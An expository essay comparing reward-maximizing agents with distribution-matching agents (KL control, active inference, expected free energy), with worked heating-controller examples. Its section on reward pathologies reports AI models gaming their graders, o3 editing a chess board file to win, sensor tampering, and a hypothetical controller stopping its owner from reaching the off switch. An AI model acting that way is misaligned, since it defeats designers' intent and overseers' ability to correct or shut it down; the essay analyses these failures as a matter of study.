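# Agents that match a desired distribution: goal stability and the failures of reward maximization

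## Reward-maximizing agents and distribution-matching agents

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. A person and a chess program are both agents, and on a generous reading so is a thermostat. Most work in economics and artificial intelligence describes an agent's goal as a number, the reward, to be made as large as possible. Such an agent is a *reward maximizer*, and it picks the behaviour with the highest expected reward. A smaller tradition, with roots in cybernetics and neuroscience, describes the goal as a probability distribution that specifies how likely each outcome should be. An agent with this kind of goal is a *distribution matcher*, and it picks the behaviour that brings the actual distribution of outcomes closest to the desired one.

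Reward maximizers have well-known failures, such as exploiting mistakes in the score or interfering with the equipment that measures it. Some supporters of distribution matching hope that an agent with no score to maximize will avoid these failures, and that its goals will also remain stable over time. Whether they are right depends largely on details that the two one-line descriptions above omit, and stating them takes a little mathematics.

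### Policies, rewards and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, sometimes with later rewards discounted.

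Chance affects how a run turns out, so an agent can aim only at the *expected* return, the average over every run its policy might produce, with likelier runs counting for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E stands for the average. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Because the rewards add up, an optimal agent may put up with a run of poor rewards for the sake of a large one at the end.

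The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single received number. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the hypothesis as a working assumption and adds that it deserves a fuller philosophical treatment. The hypothesis has a precedent in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which shows that any set of preferences that obeys certain axioms of rationality behaves like the maximization of some numerical utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues dispute how widely this view applies. They point out that a reward that depends only on the current state cannot express a preference about a pattern over time, and that using a single number assumes a person can rank every pair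 of options, which people often can't.

### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Every agent produces one by acting, because its policy and environment together yield a probability distribution over histories, which are whole sequences of actions, observations and rewards (*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2015). This is the agent's *actual distribution*. Reward maximizers and distribution matchers both have one, but a distribution matcher also has a *target distribution*, which it acts to bring about.

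Comparing the two distributions requires a measure of how unexpected an outcome is. The *surprisal* of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The name has caused confusion, because surprisal is not the feeling of surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a fish. Successful fish are nearly always in water, so being out of water has a high surprisal for a fish, whether or not it feels surprised.

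*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution's own outcomes, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

The *KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one distribution p lies from another distribution τ:

KL(p ‖ τ) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × ln( p(x) / τ(x) )

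It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping p and τ can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

A heated room gives a small example. Call an hour comfortable if the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees, and suppose the target distribution makes an hour comfortable with probability 0.9 and uncomfortable with probability 0.1. A poor heating controller manages comfort only half the time. With the actual distribution first, the divergence is

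0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

and with the target first it is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The gap between the two orders widens for a controller that never lets the room get uncomfortable at all:

| Chance that an hour is comfortable | KL(actual ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ actual) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
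| 1.0 | 0.105 | infinite |

When the actual distribution comes first, the penalty applies to outcomes that the agent brings about more often than the target specifies, and it becomes infinite if the agent ever produces an outcome to which the target gives zero probability. When the target comes first, the penalty applies to outcomes in the target that the agent omits. The value in the last row is infinite because the perfectly comfortable room never has the uncomfortable hours that the target includes.

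Most theories of distribution-matching agents put the actual distribution first. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, do so, and one attraction of this order is practical: the average runs over things that really happen to the agent, so the agent can estimate it from its own experience. They also split the divergence into two parts:

KL(p ‖ τ) = (average surprisal of what happens, as the target rates it) − (entropy of what happens)

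For the poor controller this comes to 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511, as before. To make the divergence small, an agent must therefore both bring about outcomes that are likely under the target and keep those outcomes varied. Hafner and colleagues summarize this as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

### One room, two kinds of goal

Suppose a householder instead gives the controller a reward of one point for every comfortable hour. The best policy is now the one that makes every hour comfortable, and a policy that manages 95% beats one that manages 90%. For a distribution matcher with the 0.9 target, the best policy makes exactly 90% of hours comfortable, and one that makes every hour comfortable misses the target slightly.

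That is an odd thing to want from a heating system, since nobody values one chilly hour in ten for its own sake. A householder who wants constant comfort would have to set the target probability close to 1. But the target, unlike the reward, sets a level of comfort at which the controller has done enough.

A geometric picture in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) helps show why the two agents behave differently. Each policy produces a long-run distribution over the environment's states, and the distributions an agent can reach form a region with flat sides and corners. An agent that maximizes average reward goes as far as possible across this region in the direction set by the rewards, and the farthest point is always a corner (or, in a tie, an edge). A slight change in direction can send the agent to a different corner. A distribution matcher looks for the point nearest its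 target, which can lie in the middle of the region, and a slight change in the target moves that point only slightly. This stability can fail if the target gives some outcome a probability near zero, because a tiny absolute change in that probability can then change the divergence a great deal.

### How reward maximizers go wrong

Four failures matter for the comparison. The term *reward pathology* covers all of them: a failure that comes from maximizing a score.

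The most familiar failure is exploiting a misspecified reward, where the agent scores very well on the reward its designer wrote down but does badly at what the designer intended. Van Roy opens with the traditional example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then shows how small the mistake can be. In Van Roy's example, an agent receives a reward of 0 in an ordinary state, −1 on a stepping stone, and a large amount M at a prize. The agent must cross the stepping stone to reach the prize, and afterwards it spends a long time back in the ordinary state before it can try again. Because the stepping stone leads somewhere good, the designer mistakenly gives it a modest positive reward of M/20. If M is large and the waits are long, an agent that maximizes this flawed reward walks to the stepping stone and stays there for good. It receives M/20 at every step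 under the flawed reward but loses 1 at every step under the true one, which is the worst average that any policy in this environment could achieve.

Something close to this happened when researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function fitted to people's choices between clips of play. The agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key in the game. People presumably liked to see it climb, and the trained agent stalled at the top rung.

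Researchers now usually call this behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Trained AI agents still game their grading. In tests across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*), and the worst performer, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% (Eastmoney, *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, 2026).

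An agent can also tamper with the score, or with the sensor that feeds it. A heating controller that earns points for a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a case in which the research group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against an engine it could not beat. The model edited the file that stored the board. It hacked its environment in 88% of its runs and won no game by normal play. The case is an imperfect example of tampering because the stored board in computer chess is arguably the game itself and not just a record of it, whereas a thermometer reading is clearly distinct from the temperature of the room.

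Another failure is optimizing without limit, in which the agent keeps raising the score long after anyone would want it to stop. A controller rewarded for every extra degree has no reason to stop at 21. Capping the score helps only partly if the agent can still raise its *probability* of reaching the cap. A controller that can earn at most one point for a comfortable night might install a second heater, then a third in case the first two break, even though each adds less certainty than the last.

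The remaining failure is seeking power as a means to other goals. Money, energy, information and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even though its reward does not include them. The heating controller receives no reward while it is off, so its expected return would go up if it could stop the householder from reaching the switch.

### What a stable goal requires

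Avoiding these four failures is one thing, and keeping a goal over time is another. A stable goal meets four conditions.

1. *Evidence does not overwrite it.* After a cold week, a controller should expect more cold hours. It should not start aiming for them.
2. *The agent has no incentive to alter it.* A controller that can edit its own settings could make success trivial by writing a target that matches the cold room it already has. It has no reason to do so if it judges the edit by its present target, under which a cold room is still a failure.
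3. *Later choices still serve it.* Suppose the goal is exactly one cool hour in every ten, and nine comfortable hours have gone by. A controller that keeps to its goal now lets the room cool. One that starts its calculation afresh every hour may forget that the cool hour is due.
4. *It keeps referring to the same thing in the world.* "Comfortable" has to go on meaning the temperature of the room, even if someone moves the thermometer into the kitchen, or the controller comes to represent the air as a cloud of molecules.

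The risk that evidence will change an agent's goal is more pressing for distribution matchers than for reward maximizers. A reward function is usually separate from the agent's beliefs, so learning about the weather does not change it. Some matching theories do not separate the two. Buckley and colleagues describe an organism whose preferred temperature is an expectation inside its model of the world. The organism cannot satisfy the expectation just by perceiving, so it acts. But evidence ordinarily revises expectations, so something has to prevent it from revising this one.

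Stability isn't always good in a goal. Much of the trouble with Midas's wish was that it was stable. Van Roy suggests that the story would have ended better if the genie had been unsure what the king wanted and had asked whether he meant food as well. Such an agent revises its account of the goal when it gets evidence about what the king wants. A theory of stable goals has to allow that kind of revision but rule out revision based on how the world happens to be going.

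### Where the matching picture came from

The idea that a living thing holds itself near a preferred condition, which physiologists call homeostasis, is older than reinforcement learning. A body keeps its temperature and blood chemistry within narrow bounds while conditions outside vary. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, developed this into a general account of purpose, in which a system compares its condition with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. Norbert Wiener, who founded the field, gave an early warning that applies to reward maximization. In 1960 he wrote that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

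The modern mathematics began in the late 2000s with *KL control*, which Hafner and colleagues credit to Emanuel Todorov and to Hilbert Kappen and colleagues. In KL control, an agent minimizes the divergence between the distribution of trajectories it produces and a target distribution. The target gives higher probability to trajectories with higher reward, so someone still has to supply the rewards.

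Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, went further with the *free energy principle*. Buckley and colleagues trace it to homeostasis, cybernetics, and Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century proposal that perception is a kind of inference about the causes of sensations. According to the principle, an organism must mostly stay in the conditions typical of its kind to survive, as a fish stays in water, and so must keep its surprisal low. It can't calculate surprisal directly, but it can calculate free energy, which depends only on its sensory input and internal model and is never smaller than the surprisal. It can then lower its free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting on the world. Active inference, the theory of action that Friston and colleagues built on the principle, treats goals as things the organism expects to observe.

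Supporters hoped that dropping reward would make the theory simpler, since one quantity would govern both perception and action, whereas the standard picture needs separate theories of belief and value. They also hoped the theory would cover more systems. Hafner and colleagues argue that every system has a distribution, but not every system has a utility function for which its behaviour is optimal. The boldest hope was that nobody would need to write a score. Hafner and colleagues suggest that an agent whose target is a rich model of the world will seek out surroundings it can learn to predict and will explore to learn more, "rendering task rewards optional". The drive to explore is supposed to keep it from settling for something trivial, such as sitting in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

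Hafner and colleagues concede that a KL divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled down, if the target is whatever the system does. This weakens the claim to generality, because a description that fits everything gives no reason to expect good behaviour from any particular agent. Their paper is also conceptual and reports no experiments of its own. Living things are a limited precedent for artificial agents that do without a score. Buckley and colleagues note that the theory rests on an unstated assumption that an organism's expectations help it survive, perhaps because evolution made them so. An artificial agent has no such history, so somebody has to choose its target or the model that supplies one.

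## Three objectives that are all called divergence minimization

Papers on distribution matching often use "minimizing surprise", "minimizing divergence" and "minimizing free energy" as if they meant the same thing. These are three different objectives that lead agents to behave differently, so an argument that holds for one agent can fail for another. A surprise minimizer makes its observations as probable as it can under the target distribution. A distribution matcher makes the whole spread of outcomes agree with the target. Most agents in active inference minimize *expected free energy*, an objective that also favors observations that teach the agent something.

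### Surprisal and KL divergence

With p as the actual distribution and τ as the target, a surprise minimizer makes the following sum as small as possible:

expected surprisal = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × ( −ln τ(x) )

As the heating example showed, the KL divergence is this sum minus the entropy of p, so the two scores differ only by the entropy term. A three-state world shows how much that term matters. Suppose the target gives the states probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and at each step the agent can move to any state, including one chosen at random. The figures are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

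| Behaviour | Expected surprisal | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first state | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Each state as often as the target specifies | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Each state a third of the time | 2.373 | 1.099 | 1.274 |

The surprise minimizer goes to the first state and stays there. Surprise is 0.105 nats in the first state, 2.408 in the second and 4.605 in the third, and nothing in the minimizer's score offsets the higher surprise of the other two states. The matcher's score counts the same surprise but also gives credit for variety. At the target proportions, this credit exactly offsets the average surprise, so the matcher keeps visiting all three states.

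A surprise minimizer uses its target only to find the most probable outcome. If the target probabilities of three states were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it would still spend all its time in the first state. It is in effect a reward maximizer whose reward is ln τ(x).

The matcher's advantage depends on its ability to change the entropy of its inputs. Hafner and colleagues point out that in some environments this entropy is the same whatever the agent does, for instance because every course of action is equally noisy. The entropy term is then constant, so minimizing the divergence is equivalent to minimizing surprisal.

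### Variational free energy

The agent in the three-state world could see which state it was in. Usually an agent has only observations, such as a thermometer reading, and has to infer the hidden state that caused them. It does so with a *generative model*, a probability distribution P(o, s) over observations o and hidden states s. If q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state, its *variational free energy* is

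F = the average, under q, of [ ln q(s) − ln P(o, s) ]

which is the same as

F = KL( q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

The divergence measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The other term is the surprisal of the observation. Because a divergence can't be negative, F is never below the surprisal.

Suppose a heating controller gets a cold reading and has to infer whether a window is open. Before the reading, it gave an open window a probability of 0.2. Its model makes a cold reading 90% likely if the window is open and 10% likely if it is shut, so the overall probability of a cold reading is 0.26 and its surprisal is 1.347. If the controller keeps its belief at 0.2, F is 1.863. If it raises its belief to 0.69, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 1.347. No other belief gives a lower F, so to reduce it further the controller needs a different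 reading, which it might get by turning on the heat.

F also equals *complexity* minus *accuracy*, a split that matters for the dispute below. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the old one, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the new belief. When the controller revises its belief about the window, complexity rises from 0 to 0.566 and accuracy rises from −1.863 to −0.781. Perception changes a belief when doing so raises accuracy by more than it raises complexity.

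*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that the lowest possible free energy F equals the surprisal as a matter of algebra. Neither this equality nor the name "free energy" is evidence that a physical system contains a generative model or updates beliefs.

### Expected free energy

An agent that is choosing a plan doesn't have its future observations yet, so it scores each plan by the observations it predicts. If q(o | π) is the agent's forecast under plan π, the expected free energy is

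G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ τ(o) ) + the average entropy of o given s

The divergence is known as *risk*, and measures how far the forecast lies from the target. The other term is *ambiguity*, which is high when a plan leads to states where observations are noisy, so that even an agent that knew the state couldn't say what it was about to see. The same quantity can take another form:

G(π) = (expected surprisal under τ) − (expected information gain)

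Information gain is the divergence of the agent's belief about the hidden state after an observation from its belief before. On average it equals the entropy of the observations minus the ambiguity, so the two forms agree. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives both forms and proves this equality. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add a term, *novelty*, which rewards learning about the model's fixed parameters as well as its changing states.

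Nuijten and colleagues test planners in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, where a cue tells the agent which arm to take. A variation on that maze separates all three objectives. Suppose the agent thinks each arm equally likely and can look at one of three things:

- a blank wall
- a lamp that flickers red or green at random
- a cue lamp that shows green if the reward is on the left and red if it is on the right

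The target gives a probability of one third to each possible view: blank, red and green.

| What the agent looks at | Expected surprisal | KL divergence | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Random lamp | 1.099 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| Cue lamp | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The surprise minimizer is indifferent, since every view is equally probable under its target. The matcher prefers either lamp to the wall because a lamp brings some variety, but it is indifferent between the informative lamp and the noisy one. Only the agent that minimizes expected free energy favors the informative lamp. This makes it curious, but it isn't strictly a distribution matcher, because it can reject a plan that matches its target perfectly if the match comes from noise.

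The agent's behaviour also depends on how it uses its scores. In active inference, the agent typically draws a plan at random, with better plans more likely. If it has no other reason to favour one plan over another, each plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G). If each plan in the three-state world leads to one state for certain, the three plans score 0.105, 2.408 and 4.605. The agent then picks them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which match the target exactly. An agent that always took the plan with the lowest score would go to the first state every time, as the surprise minimizer does.

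### The dispute over where expected free energy comes from

The free energy principle concerns variational free energy. If agents that obey it must also minimize expected free energy, then curiosity follows from the same principle as perception and doesn't have to be added separately. This is a large part of the theory's appeal, but Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that obeying the principle does not require minimizing expected free energy.

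They reconstruct the usual case for it as an argument by contradiction. Everything about an organism changes to minimize free energy, including whatever determines its choice of plans. An organism that expected to choose plans that raise its free energy would contradict its own nature, so it must expect to choose plans that keep free energy low in the future. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it averages over them.

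The argument assumes that G is the right future version of F. To test this, Millidge and colleagues ask what a future version ought to preserve. It should still be a divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model, and it should still be an upper bound on surprisal, because surprisal is what the principle says organisms keep low. They then write down a quantity that has both properties and name it the *free energy of the future*. With τ(o, s) as a generative model biased toward the target, the comparison is

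free energy of the future = the average of [ ln q(s | o) − ln τ(o, s) ]

expected free energy = the average of [ ln q(s | π) − ln τ(o, s) ]

The formulas differ in one place. The free energy of the future uses the agent's belief after it has seen the observation, and expected free energy uses its belief beforehand. Subtracting one from the other leaves exactly the expected information gain, so

expected free energy = (free energy of the future) − (expected information gain)

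On this account, the drive to explore comes from subtracting an information term, not from minimizing free energy. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. A change of belief counts as complexity, as it does in perception, so an agent that can choose its observations can keep complexity low by choosing ones that don't change its beliefs.

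The maze supports their main point but only part of their further point. If the agent's inferences are exact, the free energy of the future is 1.099 for all three views, the same as the expected surprisal. Seeing the cue would change the agent's beliefs, which adds 0.693 to the free energy, but it would also improve accuracy by the same amount. The agent is therefore indifferent to the cue rather than averse to it, though it still has no reason to look.

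The example also shows what goes wrong with the bound. Expected free energy gives the cue a score of 0.405, well below the expected surprisal of 1.099. A number that sits below the surprisal can fall while the surprisal stays where it is, so an agent can lower its expected free energy without making the outcomes in its target any more probable. (If the agent's inferences are poor enough, expected free energy can lie above the surprisal instead, but Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare.)

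Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence of the agent's forecast of states and observations from the biased model. It contains the same information gain term, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. In the maze it scores 0.405 for both lamps. It is a true matching objective and, like the matcher, it favors noise. As they note, it draws the agent toward states where the model's predictions of observations are uncertain.

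Defenders of expected free energy have given other grounds for it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning, and says expected free energy combines Bayesian decision theory with the theory of optimal experimental design. Those are good reasons to build an agent that minimizes expected free energy, but they don't show that anything that minimizes variational free energy must also minimize expected free energy.

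Nuijten and colleagues instead recover G from F by changing the agent's model. They multiply the generative model by a preference distribution and three "epistemic priors". One makes a plan more probable the more uncertain its future states are, another favours states that give clear observations, and the third favours observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimizing variational free energy on this model then amounts to minimizing expected free energy plus a complexity term. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes the approach as "keep the objective and change the model" and extends it to more kinds of parameter.

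This result is useful to engineers because standard inference software can now do the planning. In experiments on the T-maze and two harder environments, Nuijten and colleagues found that the added priors made agents seek information. But the result doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues, who traced the curiosity to an extra term in the score. It now comes from extra factors in the model, which were chosen because they give the desired formula. These factors are also odd as priors, since they depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to work out.

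Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, does not use expected free energy. He observes that the free energy principle does not include a precise definition of it. His agent minimizes one KL divergence, between its predictions and a model of how states and observations unfold. For past observations, this divergence is the variational free energy. For future observations, minimizing it yields predictions that the agent's actions fulfil.

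### Four formulas for one quantity

The definition of expected free energy isn't settled, even among people who accept the concept. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) collects four formulas from the literature and tries to derive them all from one. Two are given above: risk plus ambiguity, and surprisal minus information gain. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, so the target specifies which conditions should hold rather than which readings should appear. The fourth combines the entropy of the predicted states with the average log joint probability of states and observations under the target.

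In their derivation, the two formulas that put the target on observations are equal, and so are the two that put it on states. The state formulas are never smaller than the observation formulas. The gap measures how differently the agent would interpret the same observation under its forecast and under its target.

Neither definition is satisfactory. All four formulas can be connected to risk over observations, but nobody has derived that definition from more basic assumptions. Risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent eventually reaches its target, but the formula with information gain, which makes the agent's curiosity explicit, no longer follows.

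The derivation also restricts which targets the agent can have, because it assumes that states produce observations in the same way in the target as in the world model. Champion and colleagues give a numerical example that fits a thermometer with 60% accuracy. It will read "comfortable" 60% of the time in a room that is always comfortable and 40% of the time in a room that never is. No distribution of room temperatures matches a target of 80% comfortable readings. Solving for one gives a probability of 2 that the room is comfortable and −1 that it is uncomfortable.

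An agent can still pursue the impossible target, and would do best by keeping the room comfortable all the time. But its goal about readings can't be translated into a goal about the room. A revised version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* makes clear that working agents can use either kind of target, but a result about one kind may not apply to the other. The revision also describes targets over states as safer, because they never conflict with the model in this way. They can be hard to write, though, because people may be unable to interpret the hidden states of an agent built from neural networks.

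The same revision discusses a 2023 attempt by Friston and colleagues to derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that follow paths through time. In their derivation, the formulas coincide if random fluctuations are vanishingly small. But without sensory noise, each state can be identified from what the agent senses, so there is no ambiguity. Friston and colleagues accept that the ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but keep it in applications so that agents will seek out clear situations. The derivation therefore holds where the term has no effect, and the term still lacks a justification in a noisy world, where it changes what the agent does. According to the revision, the field now recognizes that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities.

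### The Action Perception Divergence

Hafner and colleagues try to avoid the proliferation of scores by starting from a single divergence. Their paper has Friston as a co-author, but it departs from standard active inference. They divide everything in and around the agent into inputs x, which come from the world, and latent variables z, which include the agent's beliefs about hidden states, the parameters of its model, and its actions and skills. The *Action Perception Divergence* is

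KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) )

where p is the actual joint distribution and τ is the target over both. The agent can reduce the divergence by changing its beliefs or by changing its inputs. It can't alter past inputs, so for the past only beliefs can adjust, and the formula reduces to variational free energy plus a constant. Future inputs depend partly on what the agent does, so there the same formula guides action.

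To show where curiosity enters, Hafner and colleagues split the divergence in two:

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = the average of KL( p(x | z) ‖ τ(x) ) − the average of [ ln τ(z | x) − ln p(z) ]

The preference term measures how far the agent's inputs are from those that are likely under the target. The information term measures how much the inputs reveal about the latent variables z. The contents of z determine what the agent becomes curious about. If z holds the model's parameters, the agent tries to learn the rules of its environment. If it holds beliefs about hidden states, the agent might open a door to see what is behind it. If it holds actions, the agent seeks influence over its future inputs, a drive known as empowerment.

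The information term appears only if the target is *expressive*, meaning that it captures how inputs and latent variables depend on each other, as a neural network world model might. The term disappears if the target treats them as independent. Hafner and colleagues argue that an expressive target also keeps the agent from settling for a trivial solution. A flexible model assigns reasonable probability to many different input streams, so an agent that matches it will visit a wide range of inputs, in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them.

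That argument relies more on the breadth of the target than on the information term. The same divergence also splits another way:

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + the average of KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x) )

Once the agent's beliefs match what the target implies given its inputs, the last term is zero and the objective reduces to matching the inputs to τ(x). The information term is then part of this matching and adds no separate incentive. Whether the agent ends up in a trivial state depends on how τ(x) spreads its probability. An expressive model helps, but constant inputs are the easiest to predict, so even a flexible model can assign a monotonous stream very high probability. Varied streams must then be numerous enough that their combined probability outweighs it.

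The proposal has more difficulty with environments where the agent can't affect the entropy of its inputs. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that matching then becomes surprise minimization, but they say that information gain about the latent variables still prevents a trivial outcome. It is hard to see how information gain could prevent this for an agent whose beliefs are fully up to date. They also think an agent in a complex environment is unlikely ever to run out of things to learn. That is plausible, but the paper has no experiments that could show how long information gain would keep preventing a trivial outcome.

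Hafner and colleagues' comparison with active inference also shows how inconsistently the terms are used. They say that active inference *maximizes* the probability of inputs, whereas their own agent *matches* a distribution, and they support this with a formula for expected free energy. That formula penalizes changes in belief. It has the same form as the quantity that Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future, which they introduced to contrast with expected free energy.

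Typical active inference agents score every possible sequence of actions before they choose. With four actions and a ten-step plan, there are more than a million sequences. Hafner and colleagues instead include the choice of actions in the same optimization as the beliefs, which lets them use the methods of large-scale reinforcement learning.

### One distribution or two

In the Action Perception Divergence, the agent uses the target τ both as a model of the world, to infer what is going on, and as a statement of what should happen. Kenny's agent also uses one model for both, which avoids the need for a second. Hafner and colleagues add that as the agent brings the world closer to the target, the target becomes a better predictor of the world.

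The two jobs can conflict, as they do for the heating controller after a cold week. If its single distribution stays at the target, the controller will forecast the next day's temperatures badly and may plan badly too. If the distribution follows the weather, the controller no longer has a target. Millidge and colleagues raise the forecasting problem when they ask how an agent with only a biased model could make the accurate inferences its plans depend on.

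A related error occurs when a planner assumes it has succeeded and then infers which actions probably led to that success. Nuijten and colleagues call this *optimistic inference*. Suppose a risky route to a goal succeeds one time in ten. A planner that assumes it reached the goal will infer that it was lucky, even though its actions can't control luck. They describe a correction to the objective that stops the planner from treating the environment's randomness as something it can choose.

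Notation has made it harder to see whether a design uses one distribution or two. Champion and colleagues complain that papers on active inference write P(o) for both the observations an agent prefers and the observations its model predicts. The preferences usually stay constant during a run while the predictions change as the agent learns, so the two can't in general be equal. In the revised version of their paper, they prove that confusing the two can leave an agent able to prefer only what it already expects. If the target agrees with the world model about which observations each state produces and what each observation implies about the state, then by Bayes' rule the target over states must equal the agent's prior expectations about them. In the revision, they also find the mistake in older presentations of the theory but not in the standard 2022 textbook.

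Other designs keep the two distributions separate from the start. Millidge and colleagues give the agent an accurate model learned from experience and a temporary copy biased toward what the agent wants. Champion and colleagues separate a forecast distribution from a target distribution, and Nuijten and colleagues write the preferences as a separate factor. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) scores a policy by how far the agent's beliefs about the future diverge from a biased model. In all of these designs, a cold week can change the forecast without changing the target, and the gap between the two gives the agent a reason to act.

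Separating them loses some of the simplicity that made the theory attractive, because somebody has to specify the target. The target then plays much the same role in the design as a reward function.

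## Whether a target distribution is a reward function in another form

Distribution matching is not just reward maximization in different notation, because a matcher's score includes an entropy term that no fixed reward on outcomes can replace. There are still grounds for suspecting that the two are equivalent. Somebody has to write the target, just as somebody has to write a reward, and the short algebra behind the suspicion is correct. If they were equivalent, every reward pathology would carry over, and the choice between the two kinds of agent would hardly matter.

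### The argument for equivalence

The argument has three premises.

1. *Every reward defines a target.* If each outcome x has a reward r(x), then τ(x) = exp(r(x)) / Z is a probability distribution that favours high rewards. Z is the sum of exp(r(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. *Every target defines a reward.* Taking logarithms turns the target back into a reward, r(x) = ln τ(x).
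3. *Minimizing the divergence from the target maximizes expected reward plus entropy.*

Hafner and colleagues use the exponential target, where x is a whole run, to bring reinforcement learning into their framework. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) states that a log probability under the target can serve as a reward, and a reward as a log probability.

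The premise about entropy takes two lines to derive. Because ln τ(x) = r(x) − ln Z,

KL(p ‖ τ) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × [ ln p(x) − r(x) + ln Z ]

= ln Z − (expected reward) − (entropy of p)

Nothing the agent does changes ln Z, so the smallest divergence goes with the largest total of expected reward and entropy.

The translation is not quite one-to-one. A reward maximizer behaves the same if someone doubles every reward, but doubling squares the odds between outcomes in the target, so that 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. A reward therefore picks out a target only together with a scale, which Da Costa and colleagues write as β:

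τ(x) = exp( β × r(x) ) / Z

The matcher then maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy. A larger β sharpens the target and gives entropy less weight. For the heating controller, a reward of one point per comfortable hour yields a whole family of targets:

| β | Target probability of a comfortable hour | Weight on entropy (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.2 |
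| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.1 |

The earlier target of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. As β grows without limit, the matcher becomes a reward maximizer, and entropy only breaks ties between behaviours with equal expected reward.

A simulation in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) shows how much the two can differ before that limit. The target had two humps, centred on 1 and 4. When the researchers maximized the expected log probability under the target, the resulting distribution collapsed into a thin spike at the target's highest point. Minimizing the divergence instead reproduced both humps almost exactly.

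Reinforcement learning objectives often include an entropy term. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. If such an agent counts as a reward maximizer, then an agent that matches a target distribution comes close to being one by definition. It is more useful to ask whether some fixed reward, with no entropy term, would lead to the same choices.

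### When active inference agents maximize reward

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent takes the actions that a reward maximizer would. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*, which a policy meets if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state at any time. An agent can find such a policy by *backward induction*, working out the best final action for every state, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present.

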